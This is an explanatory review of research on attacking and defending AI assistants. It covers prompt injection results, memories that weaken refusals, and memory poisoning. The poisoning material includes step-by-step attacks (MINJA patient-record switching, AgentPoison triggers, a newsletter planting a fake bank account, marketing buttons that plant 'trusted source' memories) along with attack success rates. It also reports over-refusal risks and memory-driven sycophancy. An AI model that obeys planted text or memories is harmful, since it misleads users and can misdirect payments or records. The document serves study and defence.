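Developers of the models under test were among the competition's sponsors, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, so the competition was not entirely independent, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants. They gave participants more information than a real attacker would have, including the whole conversation and the exact action to aim for, but did not allow a second turn.

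The results for Opus 4.5 show how much a rate depends on the test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. Anthropic also tested the model in a browser, with an automated attacker that could adapt over 100 attempts in each environment. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate |
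| --- | --- |
| Competition, all attempts | 0.5 |
| Rerun of attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5 |
| Strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7 |
| Strong attacks, ten attempts | 33.6 |
| Strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63.0 |
| Browser, model alone | 8.0 |
| Browser, with Anthropic's newer safeguards | 1.4 |

If the attempts were independent, the success rate after 100 strong attempts would be 99% rather than 63%, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others. Even 63% is far too high for an assistant with access to a bank account.

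Newer Claude models do much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a general injection test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. But zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and the browser test covered only the attacks Anthropic tried within its own software.

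Opus 5 is hard to compare with its competitors because developers publish different information. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported how the success of attacks grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, while Meta tested its open models with AgentDojo.

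A low success rate is less reassuring here than when a user attacks a chatbot directly, because an attacker can send the same email to a million people. If the attack worked on only 0.1% of their assistants, it would still succeed against 1,000 of them.

### Training and classifiers

Training on an instruction hierarchy changes how the model responds to text from different sources. Ye and colleagues trace the idea to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues. *StruQ* (2024) built a defence on a similar separation, splitting a query into an instruction part and a data part. If a user asks whether an email is trying to sell something, the email goes in the data part, where the model should ignore any commands.

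The competition results suggest that training strongly affects how well a model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The Claude and GPT models were the most resistant as groups. Meta's SecAlign-70B was trained specifically against injections but still belonged to the group of open models that the researchers describe as generally less robust.

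One reason may be that models learn a shortcut. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to separate sources relied on the position of the text. In their own probes, text registered less as a system prompt the later it came in the context window, and extra system labels made no difference. Attackers can't write a genuine label, but they can often influence where their text appears and how it sounds.

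Classifiers try to catch hostile text before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. In AgentDojo, a classifier that scanned every tool result reduced attack success to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Each tool call is another chance for a false alarm, and AgentDojo's longest tasks need 18 calls. False alarms would accumulate in the same way if THRD were used in a long conversation.

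Better classifiers may avoid much of this drawback. Anthropic's newer safeguards reduced the success rate of browser attacks on Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, while the older ones reduced it only to 10.8%. But EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier because it was worded as advice to an employee, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied with attacks designed for them.

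Most of the defences Debenedetti and colleagues tried did not reduce the number of tasks agents completed when nobody was attacking. Some raised it, perhaps because they drew the agent's attention back to the user's request. During attacks, however, every defended agent lost 15 to 20% of its usefulness, so a defence can stop an attack and still leave the user's task undone.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

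A designer can also assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and limit the damage it can do. The simplest such defence in AgentDojo is a tool filter. Before the agent reads anything from outside, it chooses the tools it will need and loses access to the rest. Summarising Maria's email takes only the tool that reads messages, so the agent can't forward her file, however convincing the stranger is.

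The tool filter reduced attack success on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 7.5%. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. If the filter gave no protection in those cases and complete protection in all the others, the success rate would fall to about 8%. The measured rate is close to this, which suggests that the filter stops nearly all attacks that need additional tools and hardly any of the others.

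A filter that limits an agent to the tools it needs for a task can't protect a task like paying a bill, because an attacker can steal money with the same payment tool. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. If the user gives several tasks in one session, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from a group that included two of AgentDojo's creators, controls individual actions instead of whole tools. A model turns the user's request into a small program before any outside text can influence the plan. Separate software then tracks data through the program and checks each tool call against a set of rules. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), these checks depend on where the data came from and how the agent is about to use it.

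For Maria's summary, the plan would be to fetch the unread messages, summarise them and show her the result. It has no step that sends a file, and the stranger's email can't add one. The model that reads the email may still treat the stranger's instructions as Maria's, but it can't call the tool that sends files.

The case is harder if Maria asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. The plan now includes sending a document whose name has to come from the email, so someone who has taken over Bob's account could request the budget file. The software would have a record that the name came from an untrusted message, and could block the call or ask Maria first. An ordinary permission to send email would allow the call regardless of where the name came from.

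Somebody has to write the rules, and strict ones will interrupt legitimate work. If the assistant asks for approval too often, Maria may start to approve everything. Some requests also don't fit a plan made in advance. If she tells the assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email says, it can't plan the work until it has read the email, and outside text then determines its actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some of the language's features make it hard to prove that data can't leak.

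None of these restrictions protects the content of the answer. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains an instruction to choose that hotel. The agent calls only the tools it should but still recommends the attacker's choice. In the competition scenario with the contract deadline, a fixed plan would prevent the assistant from marking the message as read, but the marketing email could still lead the model to leave the deadline out of the list.

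## Truthful personal memories that make a harmful request look legitimate

A stored fact about a user can weaken a model's refusals even when it is true and nobody intended that effect, whereas hidden instructions appear in an email only if an attacker writes them. Some operators in Talos's logs got help by falsely claiming to own a system. With a memory feature, the assistant's software can supply the reassuring background, which the user may have forgotten mentioning.

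### How an assistant remembers its user

Suppose Nadia tells her assistant in March that she is training as a locksmith. In June she starts a new session and asks how to open a common type of lock without its key.

1. A model reads the March conversation and picks out facts that may be useful later.
2. The software saves each fact as a short sentence, such as "The user is training as a locksmith."
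3. When Nadia starts the June session, the software adds her saved facts to the prompt.
4. The model receives these facts, known as personal context, together with her question about the lock.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *PersistBench* that ChatGPT may save facts after any turn, while Claude saves them at the end of a session. They think commercial assistants usually insert the whole list of facts into the system prompt, based on system prompts that users have extracted. Other memory systems search the saved facts and insert only the few that best match the new message.

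In the first design, Nadia's training appears in the part of the prompt that models learn to trust most. The model might therefore give it more weight than if she had mentioned it in her question, though nobody seems to have compared the two placements.

### The same requests with and without memories

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "intent legitimation" for the failure in which harmless personal context leads a model to accept a harmful request, and they built a benchmark, PS-Bench, to measure it. The memories come from long conversations in which ten fictional people discuss their routines, hobbies, work and plans. They are truthful in that they match what each person said earlier, and nobody wrote them to mislead the model.

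The team tested five models on 750 harmful requests, most of them from existing safety collections. They ran each model with each of five memory systems, which retrieved three memories per request. For the baseline, the models received the same requests and general instructions but no information about the user. An automatic detector classified an answer as harmful if it accepted the request and gave usable details. The detector agreed with human labels on 96.3% of 160 answers.

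These are the average attack success rates, in per cent:

| Model | No memory | Lowest of five memory systems | Highest of five memory systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 30.9 |

The average rose in all 25 combinations. Guo and colleagues report increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, which are relative changes equal to about 4 and 22 percentage points. The effect also differed widely between subjects. DeepSeek gave harmful answers to 1% of self-harm requests without memories and to 39.8% with a memory system called A-Mem. On requests about abuse, GPT-4o-mini usually gave slightly fewer harmful answers with memories than without.

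Some of the requests are barely harmful, such as one asking why the president is stupid. If an assistant becomes chattier with a familiar user, the success rate on requests like this could rise without the assistant becoming much more dangerous. That is a weaker reason to discount the self-harm results.

Guo and colleagues suggest that detailed memories do more damage than abstract ones, because Mem0, which they describe as storing abstract memories, raised the rate least. That was true on four of the five models, but on GPT-4o the smallest increase came from A-Mem, one of the detailed systems. Their example of Mem0's output also looks more empty than abstract, since one of its three memories reads only "Learned lots of techniques". Perhaps Mem0 did less damage because it told the model less about the user.

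### Which memories have an effect

To test whether the subject of a memory matters, the team wrote extra conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, shortage of money and loneliness. They gave each theme's conversations to the two fictional users whose characters fitted it best. Success rates rose mainly for requests related to the added theme, and stayed about the same or fell for unrelated ones. With one of the memory systems, GPT-4o's overall success rate rose only from 28.6% to 29.2%, so the new conversations seem to have affected which requests succeeded more than how many.

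This is the paper's best evidence that the content of the memories matters. If any added text worked equally well, we would not expect a larger effect on requests that match the memories. The evidence is weaker than it looks because different users had different themes, so some of the pattern could come from what those users had already said.

One of the paper's examples doesn't fit the explanation that memories make a harmful request look legitimate. A user asks how to modify a pottery kiln to melt identifying marks off metal. The model refuses when it has no memories, but with them it calls the request an intense project and starts to discuss heating elements. The retrieved memories are about hiking, cycling and camping, which give no reason to remove identifying marks. Friendly personal details may therefore make a model more likely to comply even when they are irrelevant to the request.

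The kiln request comes from a harder set of 1,986 harmful requests, which a language model wrote to suit the lives of the ten users. Without memories, Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers to 11.4% of these, about the same as for the ordinary requests. With a memory system called MemOS, the rate was 29.3%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary requests. Tailoring requests to the user therefore raised the rate of harmful answers only when the model also had memories about the user.

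Guo and colleagues warn that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk. They report the largest increase in success rate for Deborah, who has lost close relatives and friends and relies heavily on the assistant. In their figures for this model and memory system, she has the highest success rate, but the increase is slightly larger for another user, James. Each user also had a different set of requests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a user's character from the effect of the requests.

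Harmful requests also succeeded more often when the model had more personal context. On GPT-4o-mini with MemOS, the success rate was 26.4% with one retrieved memory and 31.9% with ten. Adding a written profile of the user's personality to the usual three memories raised the rate from 28.7% to 35.4%.

### How a memory changes the likely purpose

The proposed mechanism is that a memory changes the model's estimate of why the user is asking. Bayes' rule describes how such an estimate ought to change. Some invented numbers for Nadia's question show the calculation:

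odds of malice after = odds of malice before × P(memory | malicious) / P(memory | legitimate)

Suppose that half the people who ask how to open this lock are burglars, so the odds that an asker is a burglar are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a memory of locksmith training is nine times as common among the legitimate askers as among the burglars. Nadia's memory of that training then changes the odds to 1 to 9, which lowers the probability that she is a burglar from 50% to 10%.

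A model that answers her because of this memory is reasoning correctly. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, pairs the same questions with different motives. One question is how to make fire without matches, which a camper might ask out of interest and a criminal might ask to destroy evidence. A model that ignored all information about the user would have to treat both alike, and would refuse many people with good reasons for asking.

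But a memory that makes malice less likely doesn't always justify answering. If a correct answer is worth 1 unit to a legitimate user and does 4 units of harm when given to a burglar, then at a 50% chance that the user is a burglar, answering has an expected benefit of 0.5 and an expected harm of 2. If the memory lowers that chance to 10%, the figures become 0.9 and 0.4, so answering is worthwhile. If the harm were 20 units, though, the expected harm at 10% would be 2, which still exceeds the benefit. Instructions for a dangerous weapon could easily be that harmful, whatever the user's job.

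A model can also update the odds by the wrong amount. A love of hiking is probably about as common among people who remove identifying marks from metal as among people who don't, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly change. Nadia's assistant may save her course, her teacher and her practice locks as three facts, but they are mostly the same evidence. A model that counted each as a separate factor of nine would put the probability of malice at about 0.1% instead of 10%. The ratio would also be wrong if burglars created helpful memories on purpose, which *Beyond Similarity* (2026) treats as a separate threat.

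A model shouldn't judge requests about self-harm by the user's likely purpose. A user whose saved facts include depression is probably asking sincerely, and that makes a detailed answer more dangerous. The memory should therefore make the model more careful, even though it lowers the probability of malice.

Guo and colleagues didn't measure the model's estimate of the user's purpose, so the Bayesian account is an interpretation of their results. They did plot the activations of Qwen3-8B, as Chen and colleagues had done for many-shot jailbreaking. Harmful requests fell near the harmful prompts, and adding memories moved the requests towards the harmless ones.

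As with the earlier plot, there is no control, which here would be another person's memories or neutral text of the same length. A more direct test would be to ask the model to state the user's likely purpose, first with relevant memories and then with irrelevant ones.

### A reminder before the answer

The proposed remedy leaves every memory in the prompt. A model checks the retrieved memories and flags any that might make the request seem acceptable. It then writes the answering model a reminder, two to four sentences long, not to let personal facts excuse a harmful request or soften its response to one.

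On GPT-4o-mini, the reminder lowered the attack success rate from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU and from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-Mem. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that intent legitimation is the main reason memories make the model less safe. But the rate without any memories was 23.1%, so with MemOS and MemU the reminder more than cancelled the effect of the memories. On the tailored requests with A-Mem, it lowered the average rate from 35.4% to about 15%, well below the 28.4% without memories. The reminder seems to make the model more cautious in general. Testing it on a model without memories would show how much of the improvement depends on personal context.

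The reminder could make the model too cautious, because the instructions for writing it call for a refusal whenever a message even hints at harm, including when it expresses hopelessness. If someone tells a companion app that life feels meaningless, the app could refuse before offering any sympathy. The paper does not report how often the reminder makes the model refuse harmless requests.

It does report the effect on memory questions, such as when the user last did something. Scores hardly changed with MemOS and MemU. With A-Mem, they fell from 30.0 to 24.4 in one of the paper's tables and to 21.2 in another.

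### When knowing the user makes answers safer

Personal context can also make a model more careful. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave tool-using agents a short biography of the user, with or without a mention of a mental health condition. Both versions tended to make the agents refuse harmful tasks more often and complete fewer of them.

This is roughly the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. One possible reason is that a general biography rarely contains an excuse for a particular request, while a memory system retrieves facts related to that request. A model may also be more cautious when using tools than when chatting. There's no good way to choose between these explanations until someone tests both kinds of personal context on the same model with the same requests. Both studies do indicate that a safety test without personal context can give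 the wrong rate for a product that uses it.

Whether an answer is safe can depend on who is asking. Advice to fast for a day may be fine for one person but dangerous for someone with diabetes. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested this for health and financial advice by adding up to five facts about the user to the prompt. For highly vulnerable users, Claude Sonnet 4's safety score rose from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point scale. For users with few vulnerabilities, the score for health advice changed little. Even with the added facts, answers to highly vulnerable users scored about a point lower when the evaluation considered the user's full circumstances than when it didn't.

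*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports larger gains for eight models that accept both pictures and text. Knowing the user's background improved the models' scores on all five measures of safety. The gains in calming a tense situation and responding with empathy are more informative than the gain in how well the answer fits the user, because a model that knows nothing about the user can hardly do well on that measure. Without the background, models tended to offer standard advice such as consulting a professional.

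*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gave models a profile of the user and found that the models often did not adjust their answers to what was unsafe for that person. It helped to have the models reason step by step before answering.

A provider could also build the adjustment into separate software. *PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes a guardrail that reads the user's profile and chat history and gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, the guardrail allows the request, allows it with precautions, refuses but offers an alternative, or simply refuses. The profile can raise the score as well as lower it, as the example of depression requires.

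### Memories that have no place in the answer

Memories can also distort answers to ordinary, harmless questions. Pulipaka and colleagues used their benchmark, PersistBench, to test 18 models for two such failures. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another part where it is irrelevant. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model agrees with a belief the user once expressed instead of answering accurately. PersistBench has 200 cases for each failure and 100 more in which the model should use a memory.

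The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and almost 98% for sycophancy. Results for some of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |

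These rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often users will meet the problem in everyday use. A search program generated the cases by looking for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and people then checked that the cases were realistic. A model also failed a leakage or sycophancy case if any one of three answers was bad.

The memories seem to cause much of the failure. Pairing the leakage questions with memories from other cases cut failures to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate. Removing the memories from the sycophancy cases also reduced failures substantially.

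GPT-4o's results show that leakage and intent legitimation are different problems. The model had the second-lowest leakage rate in PersistBench, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments, every memory system raised its rate of harmful answers by at least ten percentage points. A model can apparently keep irrelevant facts out of its answers and still be less likely to refuse a harmful request when it remembers a relevant fact.

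*HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at newer models and focused on sensitive memories. In one case, a user wants a quiet Saturday that will help her feel like herself again. A good answer might suggest sketching and a bike ride, since the assistant knows she likes painting and cycling. A bad answer would bring up her gender transition and a support group because she said "feel like myself". The memory is true and related to her words, but she has given no sign that she wants to discuss it.

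Xu and colleagues scored, from 0 to 100, how much answers drew on earlier conversations without the user asking. Without memories, all four models scored close to zero. With the whole history in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 11.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.9, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B both scored above 80. The score assumes a strict rule that answers should leave out sensitive facts unless the current message gives a reason to use them, and some users would prefer a looser one. Adding one sentence to the prompt asking for restraint had a strong effect, so at least part of the problem may be that the models had not been told which rule to follow.

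### Filtering and sorting the memories

The simplest way to prevent a memory from doing harm is to keep it out of the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this by including only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97% because the filter removed nearly every memory.

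Letting another model choose the relevant memories was less drastic. Leakage fell to 31%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, which is understandable because a stored opinion about a subject is relevant to a question about that subject, so a good relevance filter will keep it.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) tested organising memories without removing any. A classifier sorted each user's facts under headings such as health, finance and employment before the software added them to the prompt. In the best version, the classifier could create new headings when the eleven standard ones didn't fit.

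On PersistBench, this version lowered leakage on all seven models, by an average of 8.8 percentage points from a starting rate of about 56%. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved most, from 69% to 55%. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Dividing the headings further into subheadings worked less well, reducing leakage by an average of 4.2 points. The method adds little overhead and seems worth using, although the test cases had no more than 16 memories each and a real user may accumulate hundreds.

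Sorting memories under headings had almost no effect on sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%. Hannoon and colleagues did not test harmful requests, but sorting probably wouldn't do much for intent legitimation either. Headings help a model ignore memories from unrelated parts of the user's life, but Guo and colleagues found the largest effect when the memory and the harmful request shared a theme. Nadia's locksmith training would be just as available under an employment heading, and perhaps easier to connect to her question.

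### A refusal example with a memory in it

Nobody seems to have tested a refusal demonstration against truthful memories. Guo and colleagues came closest with their written reminder.

SafeEnd's fixed example might still reduce harmful answers because it sits at the end of the prompt. But its question comes from someone the assistant knows nothing about, so the example can't show the model whether a particular fact is a good reason to answer. With Nadia's question, it might lead the model to refuse an honest trainee. The XSTest and OKTest results don't settle this, because those tests contain harmless questions without any personal context.

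To address the mechanism, the example would have to change what the model infers from a memory. It could show an assistant with a stored memory that its user is a chemist refusing to help poison someone, because the user's job doesn't make the request acceptable. On its own, this example might teach the model that personal facts are a reason to refuse. A second example, in which the assistant uses the same fact to answer a legitimate question about laboratory safety, would make the distinction clearer. Even two examples may not be enough for a model to handle new cases, where the difference between a relevant fact and an excuse can be small.

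For self-harm requests, the example should show the assistant withholding dangerous details while still supporting the user, since a flat refusal could leave a distressed person without help. For sycophancy, the example should show an accurate answer rather than a refusal. If a user with firm opinions about a diet asks whether it works, the example would have to show the assistant politely disagreeing with the opinions it remembers.

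A trial could use the harmful requests from PS-Bench, with and without memories, alongside harmless requests that a memory makes reasonable to answer. If a demonstration reduced harmful answers equally in both conditions, it would only be making the model more cautious. If it removed the difference in harmful answers between the two conditions, and the model still answered Nadia's question about her lock, it would be correcting the model's inference from the memories.

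## Entries planted in an assistant's memory

Memory poisoning means planting entries in an assistant's memory to steer later sessions. A user can do this to prepare his own later request. Nadia really had trained as a locksmith, but a burglar could falsely tell his own assistant the same thing in March and ask about the lock in June. The software would save the same sentence about both of them. An outsider can also plant an entry in someone else's assistant, making the user the victim.

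The two attackers need different defences. If the assistant asked its user to approve each new memory, a victim might notice an entry about something she never mentioned. This wouldn't stop the burglar, because he is the user and would approve the false entry himself.

### From a newsletter to a payment

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise a newsletter from her office's paper supplier. An attacker has added a sentence saying that the supplier now takes payments into a new bank account. The sentence gives no instructions and reads like ordinary news.

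| Stage | What happens | What a defender can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | At the end of the session, a model picks out facts worth keeping, including the new account | Whether the fact came from Maria or from outside text |
| Storage | The entry stays in memory for weeks | Whether it has a known source and agrees with older entries |
| Retrieval | Maria asks the assistant to pay the firm, and the software finds the entry because it concerns the same firm | Whether the source is good enough for this task |
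| Use | The assistant puts the new account number into the payment | Whether a payment depends on an unconfirmed entry |

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes writing and retrieval as two operations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the full record of that session, xₜ is the user's request, and cₜ is what the software retrieves from memory for that request. If Maria opens the newsletter in session 1 and pays the firm in session 5, the newsletter is in τ₁, but c₅ contains only the fact saved from it. A monitor limited to session 5 can examine only an honest request and a sentence about a bank account.

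An attacker who splits a task across sessions has to return for each part, so a provider that links sessions has several chances to notice the attack. The attacker in the newsletter example doesn't have to return, because Maria's own request triggers the last step.

### Success rates for outsiders

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested attackers who can only place text in material that an agent reads. They used two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same model. They measured how often the agent saved the planted content and how often a saved entry then affected a later session. These are the rates in per cent:

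| Planted content | OpenClaw, saved | OpenClaw, used later | HERMES, saved | HERMES, used later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A command to remember something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| A command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| A claim repeated until it seems important | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| A plausible false fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
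| A false record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |

An attack succeeds only if both steps work. Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for HERMES. Both systems used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES saves more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search for them. HERMES can also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, and attacks on this feature succeeded at similar rates.

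For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text directly, with a label and a warning that it was untrusted. Real tool calls might produce different rates.

Earlier attacks needed more access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can write a few records directly into the memory store, as he might if the agent relied on a public wiki. The attack searches for a trigger phrase that gives any question containing it an unusual position in the embedding space the agent uses to compare texts. The poisoned records contain the same phrase, so questions with the phrase retrieve them and other questions don't. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, the attack retrieved poisoned records 82% of the time and succeeded end to end 63% of the time. But the attacker needs some way to get the phrase into the victim's question.

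In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements with an attack called MINJA. It needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users all share one memory. For example, a hospital assistant might save each question with the reasoning it used, then retrieve similar cases as demonstrations.

1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false claim that A's records are now under patient B's number.
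2. The agent accepts the claim, looks up B and saves the exchange.
3. The attacker asks more questions about A, each time with a shorter version of the claim. The saved exchanges now work as demonstrations, so the agent still looks up B.
4. In the end the saved question looks ordinary, but the saved reasoning still leads to B.
5. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these exchanges and may return B's records.

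Averaged over six combinations of agent, model and data, the agent produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and got 76.8% of later questions about the victim wrong. The error rate on those later questions ranged from 57.0% when the attack switched patients to 98.9% when it switched products in an online shop.

Harmless questions from other users can weaken the attack. When their number rose from 25 to 100, the success rate for switching patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, although it stayed above 80% for medications and products.

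*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper fall on GPT-4o-mini. Switching patients succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only 6.67% of the time when it already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. However, the attacker was weaker than in Dong and colleagues' experiment, asking only two poisoned questions before the test instead of fifteen. The experiment also used a single pair of patients and ranked records by how many characters differed, while Dong and colleagues mainly compared meanings.

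When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the success rate rose to 38%. By then the attacker had asked four questions, so the memory contained ten records and the agent received all of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work in a hospital with millions of records.

Correct examples in the prompt seem to weaken MINJA. SafeEnd also works by adding an example, but an example of a refusal would be wrong for this attack, because a doctor who asks for her patient's records should get them.

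### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found businesses using memory poisoning for advertising. Some websites have a "summarise with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled message. The message contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers examined 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies, including health and finance businesses. Website owners can make such buttons with free tools.

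These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the entry, and it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour. The findings do show that ordinary companies, not just researchers, think the attack is worth trying.

The button also avoids one of the main defences against injected instructions, which is training models to ignore commands in web pages, because its message arrives as if the user had typed it. The software could treat text from a link as untrusted, but only if it recorded where the text came from.

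### An impatient user and a dishonest one

*Beyond Similarity* tested four memory systems with six models and considered both honest and malicious users. With honest users, truthful memories affected tasks where they didn't belong. The study measured leakage between subjects, excessive agreement, and tool-call drift, in which a memory changes the settings of an action. For example, if Maria once mentioned that she hates waiting and later asks her assistant to update a customer database, it might skip the validation step or turn off the option to undo the change.

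The malicious users plant a harmless-looking role, hobby or project, and later make a harmful request that fits it. The table gives both sets of results in per cent, with the range across the four memory systems:

| Model | Drift, no memory | Drift, with memory | Harmful answers, no memory | Harmful answers, with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.4 | 40.0–65.7 | 5.0 | 18.0–22.3 |
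| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 65.7–74.3 | 9.0 | 33.6–42.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6 | 62.9–85.7 | 2.5 | 16.8–29.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.6 | 37.1–48.6 | 0.0 | 11.2–14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.7 | 82.9–97.1 | 2.0 | 8.3–11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 77.1–91.4 | 0.0 | 17.5–22.0 |

The paper's introduction gives a drift rate of 5.1% without memory, but the rates in the table average 38.6%. With memory they average between 61% and 76%, depending on the system, so memory roughly doubles the drift rate rather than raising it more than tenfold, as the 5.1% figure would imply. The test also seems to have used fewer than the 105 cases the paper lists. Every drift rate is a multiple of 1/35, which suggests 35 cases, so a single case would change a rate by almost three percentage points. The rise for Claude is far too large for the small sample to explain.

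A bigger problem is that the comparison of harmful answers may mix two experiments. On GPT-4o-mini, three of the four rates with memory are identical to those Guo and colleagues reported for the same memory systems and the same collection of requests. But Guo and colleagues measured 23.1% without memory, while the baseline in this comparison is 2.5%. If the rates with memory come from the earlier paper and the baseline from a new run, memory may have added about 5 points instead of 26.

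The memories in that collection, PS-Bench, are also truthful, so the results may understate what an attacker could achieve by writing a false memory for a particular request.

### Why the software finds the planted fact

Most memory systems convert the request and every stored memory into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that reflect what each text is about. They then retrieve the memories with the highest cosine similarity to the request:

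S(q, v) = q·v / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

where q is the embedding of the request and v that of the memory. The score is high when two texts concern the same subject, whether or not the memory is true or should affect the answer. A planted excuse has to concern the same subject as the request it excuses, so it naturally scores well. The attacker also writes both texts and can make them match.

Once attackers can plant a fact at will, it loses its value as evidence. In the earlier calculation, the memory of locksmith training lowered the chance that Nadia was a burglar from 50% to 10%. That would be correct if, for example, 90% of legitimate askers and 10% of burglars had such a memory. If half of the burglars without one planted it, 55% of burglars would have it, and the chance would be 38%. If all of them did, the chance would be 53%, slightly higher than without the memory.

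A burglar can plant the fact with a single sentence, and the more the model relies on it, the more reason he has to plant it. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as confirmation from Nadia's training college, is still useful. An old memory is somewhat better evidence than one from the same morning, but only because a burglar would have had to plan ahead to plant it.

### A filter between the memory and the model

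The remedy in *Beyond Similarity* is MemGate, a small network that adjusts each memory's embedding before the software ranks it. It receives the request and the memory and produces a mask g, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The new score is

S′(q, v) = q·(v⊙g) / (‖q‖ ‖v⊙g‖)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. As an invented example, let q be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and v be (0.8, 0, 0.6). Only the first entry is large in both, and the similarity is 0.64. If the mask reduces that entry of v to a tenth and leaves the others alone, the similarity falls to 0.11, and other memories will probably rank higher.

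MemGate learned its masks from 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a request with one suitable and one unsuitable memory. With OpenClaw and GPT-4o-mini, it lowered leakage between subjects from 27.0% to 3.5% and harmful answers from 16.8% to 4.4%. It also raised the agent's score on LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, from 38.9 to 40.8.

It did less to reduce tool-call drift on this model. The drift rate fell from 62.9% to 54.3%, compared with 48.6% without memory. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, drift fell from at least 77.1% to no more than 28.6%. Excessive agreement hardly changed, which was also true of the relevance filter that Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

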